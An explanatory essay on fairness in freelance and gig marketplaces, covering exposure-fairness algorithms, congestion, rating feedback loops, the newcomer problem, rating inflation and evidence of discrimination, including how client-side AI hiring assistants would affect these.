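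On data from Google's local business listings and the music site Last.fm, this gave customers lists almost as relevant as the best possible for each of them. Businesses and artists lost up to 20% of their earlier exposure on average, and the losses fell on the popular ones. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, 2022) describes a later version that improves customers' lists under the same guarantees but takes longer to compute.

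The guaranteed minimum depends on the ratio of places to workers. With 20 names per customer, it is 261 showings for each local business but only two for each artist on Last.fm. Upwork has about 24 profiles per active client. If every client received one shortlist of five names, there would be places for only about a fifth of the profiles, and the formula would give a minimum of zero. A platform could instead promise a minimum over a longer period, or only to workers who are currently looking for work.

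FairRec protects clients through *envy-freeness up to one item*, which means that no client would prefer another client's list once its best name is removed. This is a reasonable test for a list of 20, but if each client sees only one name, removing it leaves nothing to envy, so every allocation passes.

Costs also depend on how much clients agree. Greenwood and colleagues define the *price of fairness* by the client who does worst:

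$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{U - U_{\text{fair}}}{U}$$

Here $U$ is the smallest fraction that any client gets of the gain their best match would give. $U_{\text{fair}}$ is the same figure when the worst-off worker does as well as possible. In the three-client example, $U$ is 1 and $U_{\text{fair}}$ is $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$, so the price is 11%. If each client preferred a different worker, all three could see their favorite and the price would be zero.

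Greenwood and colleagues tested this tradeoff by recommending new computer science papers to researchers. Guaranteeing the worst-off paper up to about 90% of the best result it could get made recommendations only slightly worse for readers, but guaranteeing the last 10% made them much worse. The loss was greater among readers with similar interests, so Greenwood and colleagues advise applying fairness rules to a whole population at once instead of to separate groups. This advice has limits on a labor marketplace, because a translator gains nothing from being shown to clients who need a plumber.

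A fairness rule that barely hurts clients when each sees one worker may hurt them much more when each sees ten. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) found this on three datasets. Guaranteeing every producer the highest possible minimum exposure took away almost none of customers' gain when each saw one recommendation, but 15% to 25% of it when each saw ten. A moderate minimum sometimes raised simulated sales, because it moved exposure away from producers who already had plenty.

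The loss from longer lists is probably smaller for a client who hires one person. Seputis and colleagues add up the relevance of all ten workers on a list, but this client mainly needs one very good worker. If the three clients in the example each saw two names, the platform could show them A and B, A and C, and B and C, so that each worker appeared twice. If A could take more than one job and each client hired the better of their two, the clients would get 2.6 out of a possible 2.7.

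The largest measured loss comes from giving strong priority to the people who have least. Do and colleagues simulated recommendations among 13,000 Twitter users, counting two people who followed each other as a good match. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −5 raised the combined gain of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but the total for everyone fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. A platform that helped its least successful members this much would lose most of its successful matches.

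### Which clients bear the cost

Averages can hide large losses to a few clients, and Greenwood and colleagues show how new clients could suffer them. If a platform knows nothing about a client, it assumes she has average tastes, so she appears to have only weak preferences among workers. A program that tries to give unpopular workers exposure with the least loss to clients will then show them to her. In theory, she could lose almost all the benefit of the recommendations. In the test with research papers, fairness did not make new readers worse off on average, but only because their recommendations were already poor.

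Flexible clients face a similar problem. Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument by Farastu and colleagues that fairness rules place more of the burden on people who will accept many options, which gives everyone a reason to seem pickier than they are. An AI assistant could make a client seem pickier by presenting every preference as a requirement.

Clients would have trouble noticing any of this. Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), who worked at LinkedIn, point out in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces* that searchers can see whether one group dominates their results but not whether other people get better ones. They were not very worried, because companies already have a commercial reason to improve results for poorly served searchers. That reason is weaker for clients who spend little.

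Their framework separately tracks what members gain from searching and from appearing in other people's searches. Gains from appearing add up over time, with older appearances counting for less. The software then chooses each new list to give the searcher the best results it can while keeping groups' gains in balance.

In a simulation, 1,000 members received suggestions of ten people to connect with. A fairness adjustment reduced one group's share of the gains from being suggested from 71% to 54%. The measure of searchers' gains changed little, from 0.510 to 0.502, but it compares the two groups of searchers with each other and would not detect a loss that affected both equally. The result therefore does not rule out that the adjustment made searchers worse off.

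### When exposure does not become income

In *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) object that all these methods allocate attention, but workers need paid work. Clients may discriminate against a worker after seeing her, as they did in the TaskRabbit experiment by Sühr and colleagues. A candidate also gains nothing from attention that arrives after someone else has the job. Even equal exposure can be plainly unfair, depending on which clients see which workers. Saito and Joachims give the example of a platform that gives men and women equal exposure but shows men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones.

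Saito and Joachims respond by measuring the effect on each worker directly. In their small example, two clients each see one of two workers, here called Gil and Hana. Gil's relevance is 0.8 to the first client and 0.5 to the second. Hana's is 0.3 and 0.4.

| Rule | Gil's gain | Hana's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant worker for each client | 1.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
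| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of gains | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Under proportional exposure, Hana gets 0.7 showings out of two, all with the second client. Her gain is 0.28, less than the 0.35 she would get if the platform chose at random. She would also rather have Gil's showings, which would be worth 0.42 to her. Maximizing the product means always showing Gil to the first client and Hana to the second. Both workers then do better than under a random choice, and neither envies the other, while the clients' total falls only from 1.23 to 1.20.

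The product rule also avoids having to choose how exposure should scale with relevance. Saito and Joachims argue that nobody has given a good reason to make exposure proportional to relevance instead of, say, relevance squared. In their larger experiments, the product rule left almost no envy, even when the relevance estimates contained errors.

Another reply is to include money. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, multiply a worker's exposure $e_j(t)$ at each moment by the income $\mu_j(t)$ that one unit of exposure brings at that moment:

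$$\text{Income}_j = \sum_t e_j(t)\,\mu_j(t)$$

A series of rankings is fair if people's income is proportional to their relevance. In tests, a ranking method designed for this goal came closer to it than methods designed for fair exposure, with similar quality for users. Li and colleagues built the income figures from advertising and shopping logs, so the tests show that a platform can aim at income once it knows $\mu_j(t)$, but not how well anyone can estimate $\mu_j(t)$ for freelancers.

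Workers also want different amounts of work. A parent may want ten hours a week, while an equally skilled designer needs a full-time income. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) proposes measuring each provider's gains against that provider's own needs, and treats fair exposure as the special case in which all providers want only to be seen. A labor marketplace using this approach would have to ask workers how much work they want, and workers might exaggerate if a higher answer brought more exposure.

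None of these changes removes the bias that relevance scores pick up from prejudiced clients.

### Workers with limited time

Clients who contact a fully booked worker waste their time. *Congestion* occurs when someone receives more requests than they can handle. The closest evidence on how rankings cause it comes from online dating, where people also have limited time and both sides must agree.

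*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) uses predictions from CoupLink, a dating service. Ranking people only by how well they suited the searcher concentrated most recommendations on a small group, who then received more interest than they could respond to. Counting every predicted date overstated how well this ranking worked. When the study accounted for this congestion, limiting how often each person was recommended produced more dates that were likely to happen.

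The best limits were loose enough to affect only exceptionally popular people, and they capped the number of likes or dates a person could expect rather than the number of people who saw the profile. Under a similar cap on a freelance marketplace, a designer with time for one job and a 30% chance of an offer from each client who sees her might appear on about three shortlists at a time. A less popular designer could appear on more. The study suggests that its approach would extend to hiring and gig work but does not test it there.

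Evidence from the job market supports this. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a paper on recommending New York City high schools that have limited places, cites a large trial of online job-search advice by Altmann and colleagues. The advice raised employment and earnings by less when more people received it. One likely reason is that people who follow the same advice compete for the same openings. On a freelance marketplace, the crowding can instead come from clients trying to hire the same few workers.

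Many recommendation systems do not account for the problem. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) acknowledges that its own system ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker and may send many people to the same one. Preventing that would require matching all job seekers to vacancies together, with a limit on how often each vacancy could be recommended.

### Why one client's assistant cannot balance the market

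An AI assistant that a client brings to the marketplace cannot make such an assignment. It can estimate how well A, B and C suit its own client, but it has no information about who else is hiring, which workers they have seen or how many offers A already has. If three clients each bring an assistant, all three assistants will probably choose A. When A can take only one job, the clients get a total of 0.9, even though each assistant chose sensibly for its own client.

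If each assistant instead picks one of the three workers at random, with equal chances, the clients can expect a total of about 1.69. That is much better than 0.9 but well short of 2.4. All three assistants pick different workers only 22% of the time, so they would have to coordinate to get the rest of the gain.

According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), some lists, such as those of job candidates, may need to be fair to protected groups every time. An assistant can check a single shortlist for this kind of fairness, but it cannot guarantee every worker a minimum or tell which worker in the market has the least.

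The platform has the information to do both, and it does not need to solve the whole problem again for every search. Basu and colleagues solve it at intervals and keep a few numbers from the solution. The software uses those numbers to adjust each new list quickly. A platform could make similar adjustments before it sends names to a client's assistant. For example, once A had appeared on one shortlist, the platform could lower A's score below B's for the next client.

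The assistant would then have to rely on scores that mix a worker's fit with the needs of the rest of the market. It would be better if the platform reported the two separately, along with whether each worker has time for the job. The assistant could then tell its client that worker A is the closest match but is probably busy, and that worker B is nearly as good and free to start.

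## Ratings, newcomers and feedback

Platforms estimate a worker's relevance partly from ratings, and a worker can earn ratings only by getting jobs. Her current rank therefore affects the evidence the platform will later use to rank her.

### How ratings bring more ratings

The loop has four steps:

1. A worker finishes a job and the client rates her.
2. The rating moves her up in the search results and makes clients more willing to choose her.
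3. More clients see her, so she gets more jobs.
4. Those jobs bring more ratings.

*Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) measured part of this loop on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs and the default order of the bids depends partly on ratings and experience. The data cover 2.7 million bids on 83,210 programming jobs in 2018. For the same worker at the same price, a first five-star review raised the chance of winning a job by 46%, and the first ten raised it by 158%. Reviews below five stars helped less but still helped, probably because they show that a worker has experience.

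On gig platforms, the dispatch software creates a feedback loop between ratings and work. High ratings can bring a driver or courier more work, and low ones can lead the platform to close the account, according to *Resilience through resistance*, a 2026 article on how workers cope with control by algorithms.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use a formula that shows why early ratings matter so much. A worker's public score $R$ is:

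$$R = \frac{r + Wa}{r + s + W}$$

A job of quality $y$, between 0 and 1, adds $y$ to the good evidence $r$ and $1-y$ to the bad evidence $s$. The market's average score is $a$, and $W$ sets the weight of that average. In the full version, older evidence also loses weight over time.

A newcomer has no completed jobs to rate, so her score starts at the average. If the average is 0.7 and $W$ is 1, a first job with a quality of 0.9 raises her score to 0.80, while one with a quality of 0.3 lowers it to 0.50. The same bad job would lower the score of a worker with ten earlier jobs at 0.8 only from 0.79 to 0.75. Raising $W$ to 4 would protect the newcomer from a bad first job, which would lower her score only to 0.62, but a good first job would raise it only to 0.74.

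Human workers have limited time, which leaves some jobs for others. Chiu and colleagues simulated a market of AI workers that could take several jobs at once, and the top-rated ones captured a larger share as their capacity grew. Separate ratings for different skills reduced this concentration. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types.

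### The newcomer problem

The *newcomer problem* is that clients do not hire a worker without ratings, so she cannot earn any. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, collected the profiles of 10,818 data-entry freelancers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan from a large global platform and found that 44% had never completed a job there. Some may have lost interest soon after signing up, but competition was also heavy, with an average of 64 applications per job.

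Each client can have good reason to avoid newcomers even when the market would gain from trying them. Suppose a client can hire a known worker who is worth 0.75 to her, or a newcomer at the same price who is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.5. The newcomer's expected worth is 0.7, so the client can expect to lose 0.05 by choosing the newcomer.

If the newcomer turns out to be worth 0.9, every later client who hires her gains 0.15 over the known worker. If she turns out to be worth 0.5, later clients go back to the known worker and lose nothing. The expected gain on each later job is therefore half of 0.15, or 0.075. After $n$ later jobs, the trial has produced a net gain of:

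$$0.075\,n - 0.05$$

One later job makes up for the loss on the trial, and after ten the net gain is 0.70. The gain comes from the chance that the newcomer is much better than the known worker. Trying a newcomer who is equally likely to be worth 0.72 or 0.68 involves the same loss, but nobody would hire her again over the known worker.

The client who runs the trial may not benefit from it. In a sample of Freelancer.com workers that Cui followed, 89% of jobs were between a client and a worker who never worked together again. A client with only one job to fill bears the 0.05 loss, while the benefit goes to other clients.

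### What a first job does for a newcomer

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) tested whether a first job and a rating help workers. In 2010 she invited data-entry workers on oDesk, a marketplace that later became part of Upwork, to apply for jobs of up to ten hours. From 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, she picked 952 at random to hire. Most of them had never had a job on oDesk.

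Everyone who did the work got a public rating based on speed, accuracy and how well they followed instructions. Half of the hired workers could get only a short comment, such as "It was a pleasure working with [name]." The other half could also get details of their performance if they scored at least four stars.

The table shows what happened in the next two months, leaving out the experimental jobs.

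| Group | Found other work on oDesk | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| New workers, not hired by Pallais | 12% | $10 |
| New workers, hired with a short comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced workers, not hired by Pallais | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced workers, hired with a short comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced workers, hired with a detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

New workers' earnings almost tripled. One more ordinary rating had no detectable benefit for experienced workers, but detailed comments helped them. For new workers, detailed comments added little to the effect of the job and rating.

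The timing suggests that clients were responding to the ratings. For nine to eleven days, other clients could see that Pallais had hired someone but not how well the worker had performed. In the first week of that period, hired workers were no more likely than those not hired to find other work. The difference appeared in the week after the ratings became public.

To check whether the workers she hired had taken jobs from others, Pallais compared job categories that the experiment affected strongly with those it barely affected. She estimated that total work on oDesk rose by 950 hours a week. The workers she had hired were working 1,010 extra hours, so only about 6% of their new work seems to have displaced other people's. This estimate is less certain than the results in the table because it compares trends across categories. Wages in the affected categories also fell, so some established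 workers may have lost pay.

Even under her most cautious assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700, although the data the workers entered had no use. This supports the idea that clients had been trying too few newcomers.

Cui's model estimates the same effect in dollars. For a typical new worker, a first review and the experience that comes with it are worth about $305, more than the $210 that an average job pays. The worker gets 35% of that value, and clients who may hire her later get 65%. Hiring her instead of a similar worker with ten good reviews costs the client $68 on average, but adds $117 to future gains for workers and clients.

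### Why a client's assistant tries too few newcomers

An AI assistant loyal to one client has no reason to count the benefit to later clients of hiring a newcomer. If its client has a single job to fill, it should always pick the known worker at 0.75 over the newcomer at 0.70. People who hire for themselves sometimes take a chance on a newcomer because they like her portfolio. Many careers start with such hires, and assistants would make far fewer of them.

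A client who hires regularly has a reason to try newcomers, since she can keep hiring the good ones. But she would do better if another client tried them first, and her AI assistant could wait for that client's rating.

Assistants may also prevent newcomers from finding work by applying for jobs themselves, as they do now. After Pallais' experiment, fewer than 9% of the applications sent by the workers she had hired came from clients' invitations. The workers found the other jobs themselves. If an assistant searches for candidates and only considers the few it invites, a newcomer who would have applied may never get the chance. An assistant that first filters out candidates with low scores or short work histories excludes newcomers before it considers their prices or portfolios. A language model that penalizes missing ratings would put them at a further disadvantage.

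Assistants could also overestimate how much their clients care about ratings if they rely on common beliefs about what clients want. Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, asked recruiters on a large European freelance platform to evaluate 25 realistic profiles each, with details such as reputation and price varied at random. Other recruiters and freelancers then predicted those evaluations and could earn more for accurate answers. Recruiters did value a good reputation on the platform, but both groups of predictors substantially overestimated how much. It would therefore be better for an assistant to ask the client how much reputation matters for the job.

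### Rating inflation

The newcomer example assumes that one job reveals a worker's true worth to everyone. *Rating inflation*, in which clients give higher ratings without being more satisfied, makes this less likely because the same number of stars comes to mean less.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied ratings in a large online labor market. The share of jobs rated five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To separate better work from softer standards, they compared the stars with the words in clients' reviews. More than half of the rise in scores was inflation. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

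The platform had also begun asking clients for a private score, which neither the worker nor other clients could see. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Clients almost never gave a worker good private feedback and a poor public rating.

After ten months, the platform began to publish averages of the private scores, grouped so that workers could not normally tell who had given which score. The scores started to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Clients seem to have wanted to avoid harming workers' prospects. Fear of angry workers cannot explain the rise, because the clients remained anonymous. A platform that used private scores in its rankings without telling clients might get honest scores for a while, but probably not after clients learned that the scores mattered.

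An example shows how rating inflation can affect newcomers. Suppose a newcomer worth 0.9 gets five stars on 95% of jobs and one worth 0.5 gets them on 75%. If the two types are equally common, 85% of their ratings are five stars. The table shows what later clients should conclude from these ratings.

| Newcomer's record | Chance that she is worth 0.9 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 50% | 0.70 |
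| One five-star rating | 56% | 0.72 |
| Two five-star ratings | 62% | 0.746 |
| Three five-star ratings | 67% | 0.77 |
| One rating below five stars | 17% | 0.57 |

The newcomer needs three perfect ratings before a client should prefer her to the known worker at 0.75, and one lower rating can keep her from being hired again. The first client's trial therefore helps later clients much less than it did in the simple example, and two more clients must take a chance on her before the market benefits.

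This also affects how far Pallais' results apply today. Before her experiment, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk had a rating of exactly five. Where more workers have perfect scores, one good rating probably helps a newcomer less.

### Stars, thumbs and the racial gap

When almost everyone gets five stars, four stars is a bad rating, even if the client meant it as praise. Small differences in how generously clients rate workers can then have large effects. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down.

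Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* covers 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers were also almost four percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating. The platform used ratings to set pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. At $40,000 a year, that gap would cost a worker $3,600.

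After the switch from stars to thumbs, the gaps in ratings and income between white and non-white workers disappeared. With thumbs, 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' ratings were positive. Rice Business specifies that the disparity disappeared for new workers, who had no earlier star ratings.

The platform did not announce the change, so customers could not have prepared for it or timed their hiring around it. But this was one change on one platform, and *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, acknowledges that the study covered only men. The effect on income might also be smaller on a marketplace where workers set their own prices, because this platform tied pay to ratings.

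Online experiments suggest why thumbs ratings helped. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality rated non-white workers lower on the five-star scale, but this attitude had less effect on a thumbs scale. Telling people to think only about whether the work was good or bad also reduced the gap, even when they still used stars, according to the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. A platform could therefore try giving raters this instruction before it changes its scale.

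Thumbs ratings make it harder for excellent newcomers to stand out, though, because if 95% of ratings are positive, one more thumbs up is weak evidence of excellence. The researchers suggest that platforms needing more detail could ask several yes-or-no questions about well-defined criteria. Pallais' experiment supports asking about deadlines in particular. Among workers with four or five stars, revealing that someone had met the deadline raised two-month earnings by an average of $24, while revealing a missed deadline lowered them by $35. Details about speed and accuracy had no clear effect, perhaps because clients usually had to click to see them. A platform can often check a delivery date in its own records, which leaves less room for prejudice than asking clients for stars or a written review.

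### Remedies for newcomers

Newcomers can partly solve the problem themselves by charging less. Ahmed and colleagues sent 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs from four profiles they created, two with good records and two with none. Some applications asked for the client's full budget and others for 80% of it.

| Applicant and price | Client opened the application | Client replied |
|---|---|---|
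| Experienced, full budget | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Experienced, 80% of budget | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Newcomer, full budget | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Newcomer, 80% of budget | 9.4% | 5.3% |

With a 20% discount, the newcomer did about as well as an experienced worker at full price. Yet in a separate set of real applications, only 17% of inexperienced workers bid below the budget. In a survey of 481 newcomers, 44% thought a low price could make clients suspect low-quality work. Telling workers that a particular employer would not read a low bid that way raised the share who bid below its budget from 5.5% to 20.5%. A worker's assistant could give similar advice at almost no cost.

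Discounts make the newcomer pay for the trial, and she may be the person least able to afford it. They also cannot fully solve the problem, because a newcomer will give up only as much pay now as she expects to earn back later, and most of the benefit goes to clients. In Cui's model, newcomers who consider future earnings bid less and so get many more first jobs than if they considered only current pay, but still fewer than would be best for the market.

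*Trial subsidies* can fill the rest of the gap. Cui simulated a platform that pays part of the price when a client hires someone with no reviews. A 30% subsidy maximized the combined gains of workers, clients and the platform, raising them by 22%. The platform did best with a 20% subsidy, which still achieved 80% of that improvement. Newcomers raised their bids in response, so clients did not receive the full discount. These figures come from a model of one market, but they are consistent with Pallais' experiment, which found that paying for first jobs can be worth the cost.

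*Reserved exposure* costs the platform less. The platform could reserve one in every five shortlist places for a newcomer, chosen at random from those who meet a basic standard. It should favor people who might turn out to be excellent over people who are predictably average, because only the first group can make a trial worthwhile. The client can still choose someone else.

The applications that Ahmed and colleagues sent offer indirect support for reserved exposure. At full price, clients opened newcomers' applications 48% as often as experienced workers' and replied to them 65% as often. Much of the disadvantage therefore seems to arise before a client reads the application, which is where reserved exposure would help. But the clients who opened a newcomer's application may have been unusually willing to try one, so a reserved place would probably bring fewer replies than these numbers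 suggest.

Certificates seem to do little to help new workers get a first job. *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2024) followed 46,791 workers on a freelance platform that offered more than 300 skill tests. Passing a test raised earnings by 8.9% over the next two weeks, mainly because workers won higher-value projects. They won only about one extra project for every 63 certificates. New workers saw a larger rise in project value than others but still won few extra projects. A multiple-choice test can show that someone knows a programming language, but not that they answer messages or finish on time.

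*Portable ratings* would let a worker take her record from one platform to another. This would be fair to an experienced designer who changes platforms and would otherwise have to start again without one. Portable ratings would do little for people with no record anywhere, who made up more than 80% of the 481 newcomers Ahmed and colleagues surveyed. Platforms would also have to allow for different levels of rating inflation, since 4.8 stars may be excellent on one platform and below average on another.

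*Ratings adjusted for the rater* account for how strictly each client rates. The simplest version compares each rating with the client's usual one, so four stars from a strict client can count for more than five from a generous one. This requires several ratings from each client, but more than half of the employers on oDesk had posted only one job. The adjustment also can't distinguish between workers rated by a client who gives everyone five stars.

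A more ambitious version accounts for what each client likes. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) found in an online experiment that average ratings helped when all consumers wanted the same thing. When tastes differed, average ratings did not raise earnings overall but shifted them toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings favored. Filtering ratings by the type of person who gave them helped correct this. With such a filter, a client who wants plain, fast work could see how similar clients rated a designer, and a few early ratings from clients with other tastes would do the designer less harm.

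### Should clients pay for the market's learning?

A client might object that she came to hire a designer, not to test one for her competitors. If her assistant gives her a worker with an expected worth of 0.70 when it could have found one worth 0.75, it has spent her money to help other people without asking her. This matters most to a small business with one urgent job, which gets no later chance to benefit from such tests.

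One reply is that this client benefits from trials that other clients ran. The known worker at 0.75 was once a newcomer, and somebody took the risk of hiring her first. If each trial leads to nine later jobs, the ten clients gain an average of 0.0625 per job. Clients who did not know which of the ten they would be should therefore welcome a rule that requires some trials.

This reply justifies running the trials, but it doesn't show that the first client should bear the loss of 0.05 while the others gain. The platform could subsidize the first hire from its fees on later jobs, so that the people who benefit would fund it and the first client would lose nothing in expectation. Without a subsidy, the client's assistant can still include a newcomer if it tells the client that the newcomer has no record, what she charges and why she might be worth trying. The objection still holds against an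 assistant that hides the risk or presents the newcomer as the worker it expects to do the job best.

### When workers rate clients

By rating clients, workers can warn each other about those who pay late, keep changing the task or reject good work. *Resilience through resistance* cites survey figures in which 34% of workers on freelance platforms said a client had rejected their work, and many considered the rejection unjustified.

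The marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied hides the client's and worker's ratings of each other until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed. This prevents either from retaliating against a bad rating with one of their own. It does not remove their reluctance to harm each other's prospects, and the researchers expect ratings of clients to inflate for the same reasons as ratings of workers.

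Newcomers who offer low prices particularly need clients' ratings, since a low price might attract clients who exploit inexperienced people. Reassuringly, in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, clients with higher ratings were twice as likely as those with lower ratings to respond positively to newcomers' low bids. But clients' ratings may be inflated too, so they are an imperfect guide to how clients treat workers.

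However, workers may give the ratings little weight. When Deschamps and colleagues showed freelancers realistic job offers, pay and remote work mattered a great deal to them, but the client's reputation mattered little. A worker's assistant could check each client's record before drafting a proposal. But if it rejected every client without ratings, new clients would have trouble hiring.

AI assistants also make it harder to tell whom a rating describes. A worker may give a client two stars because the client's assistant described the job badly or sent contradictory instructions, even though the client paid promptly. Rating payment, the job description and communication separately would help later workers tell a bad client from a bad assistant.

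## Evidence of discrimination on gig platforms

Workers from one group can earn less than workers from another for several reasons, and the size of the gap does not reveal the cause. Four causes matter most on gig and freelance platforms:

- *Clients prefer one group.* A client chooses a white mover over a Black mover with the same record and price.
- *Software learns from those clients.* The platform ranks workers by clicks and ratings, so the next client sees the Black mover further down the page.
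- *A neutral rule burdens one group.* The platform lowers the score of everyone who cancels at short notice, and parents of young children have to cancel more often.
- *Experience, hours or other choices differ.* One group has spent less time on the platform on average, or works where demand is lower.

Discrimination and inexperience can reinforce each other. A mover whom clients avoid completes fewer jobs and so gains less experience. Researchers will miss this part of the discrimination if they compare only workers with equal experience, but if they ignore experience, they may mistake the effect of an ordinary difference in experience for prejudice.

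### A ranking based only on clicks

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the trait burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. These laws often protect employees more clearly than freelancers, but the distinction still helps sort the evidence from platforms.

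Suppose five white and five Black movers would each suit 80% of clients, but one client in ten never clicks on a Black mover. If all ten movers get the same attention at first, 80% of the clients who see a white mover click, compared with 72% of those who see a Black mover. The platform then sorts by click rate, which puts the five white movers on top. With the standard exposure weights, the Black movers get 46% less exposure than the white movers and, because some clients still skip them, 51% fewer clicks. A shortlist of five would include no Black movers.

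The clients who skip Black movers are treating people differently because of race. The platform is harder to accuse of this if its software has no data on race. The accusation would be stronger if the software learned from names and photos, or if the company kept the ranking because it disadvantaged Black workers.

Disparate impact describes the platform's role better, because sorting by clicks is a neutral rule with a very unequal result. The platform could reply that the rule serves a real business purpose, since clicks predict whom clients will hire. The question would then be whether another rule, such as ranking movers by completed jobs and punctuality, could serve that purpose with less unequal results.

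### How clients choose

Some of the best recent evidence on clients' choices comes from BlaBlaCar, a French carpooling service where drivers sell seats on long trips they are already making. The drivers are amateurs, but passengers compare their names, photos, prices and reviews much as clients compare freelancers. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) uses listings for trips to and from Paris between July 2017 and March 2019. Ethnic minority drivers with few or no reviews earned 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers. They charged slightly less, but fewer people viewed their listings and they sold fewer seats. For drivers with more than twenty reviews, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

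The gap might also have narrowed because the drivers who did worst gave up. A rail strike in 2018 offered a better test of whether reviews helped. Rail workers struck on two days in every five for almost three months, and drivers who drove on those days filled about 50% more seats and so collected reviews faster. Afterwards, they earned more than drivers who had not driven during the strike, and the gain was 61% larger for minority drivers.

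Economists distinguish disliking a group from believing that its members do worse work. Better information about a worker can correct a false belief but may do little about dislike. Lambin and Palikot's model of passengers' choices points to false beliefs. Fitted to their bookings, the model implies that passengers expected a quality of 3.06 out of 5 from a minority driver with no reviews, yet they rated such drivers 4.92 on average after the ride.

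In the model, a new minority driver can expect about €33 less profit over time than a new nonminority driver. The gap would shrink to about €17 if passengers had accurate expectations, and grow to about €49 if reviews never corrected their false ones. The remaining €17 comes from a difference of about a tenth of a point in ratings, which in the model reflects a real difference in quality. If some passengers rate minority drivers unfairly, prejudice explains part of that €17 too.

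Minority drivers also pay for the correction themselves. New minority drivers set prices 7.2% below the level that would maximize their immediate profit, compared with 4.7% below for other new drivers.

In the model, more precise ratings would narrow the gap and noisier ones would widen it. Yet the racial gap on the home-services platform disappeared after it replaced five-star ratings with a simpler thumbs up or down. The two results may be compatible, because the noise in the model is random, while the extra detail in a five-star scale may have given prejudiced clients more ways to mark workers down.

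*Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2025) reports an experiment that gave employers accurate information about the productivity of Black and white workers. How the employers responded depended on their implicit biases.

Experiments with freelance profiles give a more mixed picture. Deschamps and colleagues randomly varied the names and blurred photos on profiles shown to 348 recruiters in France, which isolates their effect from that of the worker's record. Recruiters were as interested in hiring women as men, and as interested in workers of North African or Middle Eastern origin as in those of European origin. However, they thought workers of North African or Middle Eastern origin were slightly less likely to accept an offer, by 5% of a standard deviation. These workers might therefore still lose some jobs on a platform where recruiters make the first contact.

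Deschamps and colleagues cite a large French study of ordinary job applications that found about 30% fewer callbacks for applicants of the same origin. They suggest that there is less discrimination in freelancing because the jobs are short, well defined and often remote. The design of their own study may also have left recruiters with fewer doubts about the workers, since every profile belonged to someone who was available, lived in the recruiter's region, spoke fluent French and had the skills the recruiter requested. On a real marketplace, a client with less information might rely on stereotypes.

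Zheng (2025), in *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, used a language model to write pairs of closely matched freelancer profiles, then asked paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk whom they would hire. Participants chose men with American names over men with Indian names in 61% of 488 comparisons, and women with American names over women with Indian names in 55% of 499. They chose women over men of the same nationality about 52% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference.

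Both freelance experiments therefore found no clear penalty for women at the hiring stage, but their results on workers' origin differed. The experiments covered different groups and countries, and their stakes were different too. The French recruiters expected the platform to recommend real workers based on their answers, while Zheng's participants hired nobody. The French result is probably the better guide to how experienced clients behave on a marketplace for skilled work. Neither experiment can show what happens when a platform ranks the profiles before clients see them.

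### Reviews and search results

*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) examined the profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit and 9,788 on Fiverr, collected in late 2015. Paid raters judged each worker's gender and race from the profile photo, as a client might. The researchers then compared reviews, ratings and search positions by perceived gender and race, adjusting for other details on the profiles.

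On TaskRabbit, white women had 10% fewer reviews than white men with similar records, including the number of completed tasks. Clients therefore seem to have reviewed these women less often for the same amount of work. On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than white workers, but this comparison does not adjust for completed jobs. Black workers may have had fewer jobs, fewer reviews per job, or both.

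Black workers also had lower ratings on both platforms. On TaskRabbit, they averaged 97% positive ratings, against 98% for white workers. That one-point gap can matter a good deal because it falls next to a cutoff. TaskRabbit gave its "Elite" badge to very active workers with 98% positive reviews, and Elite workers had more reviews.

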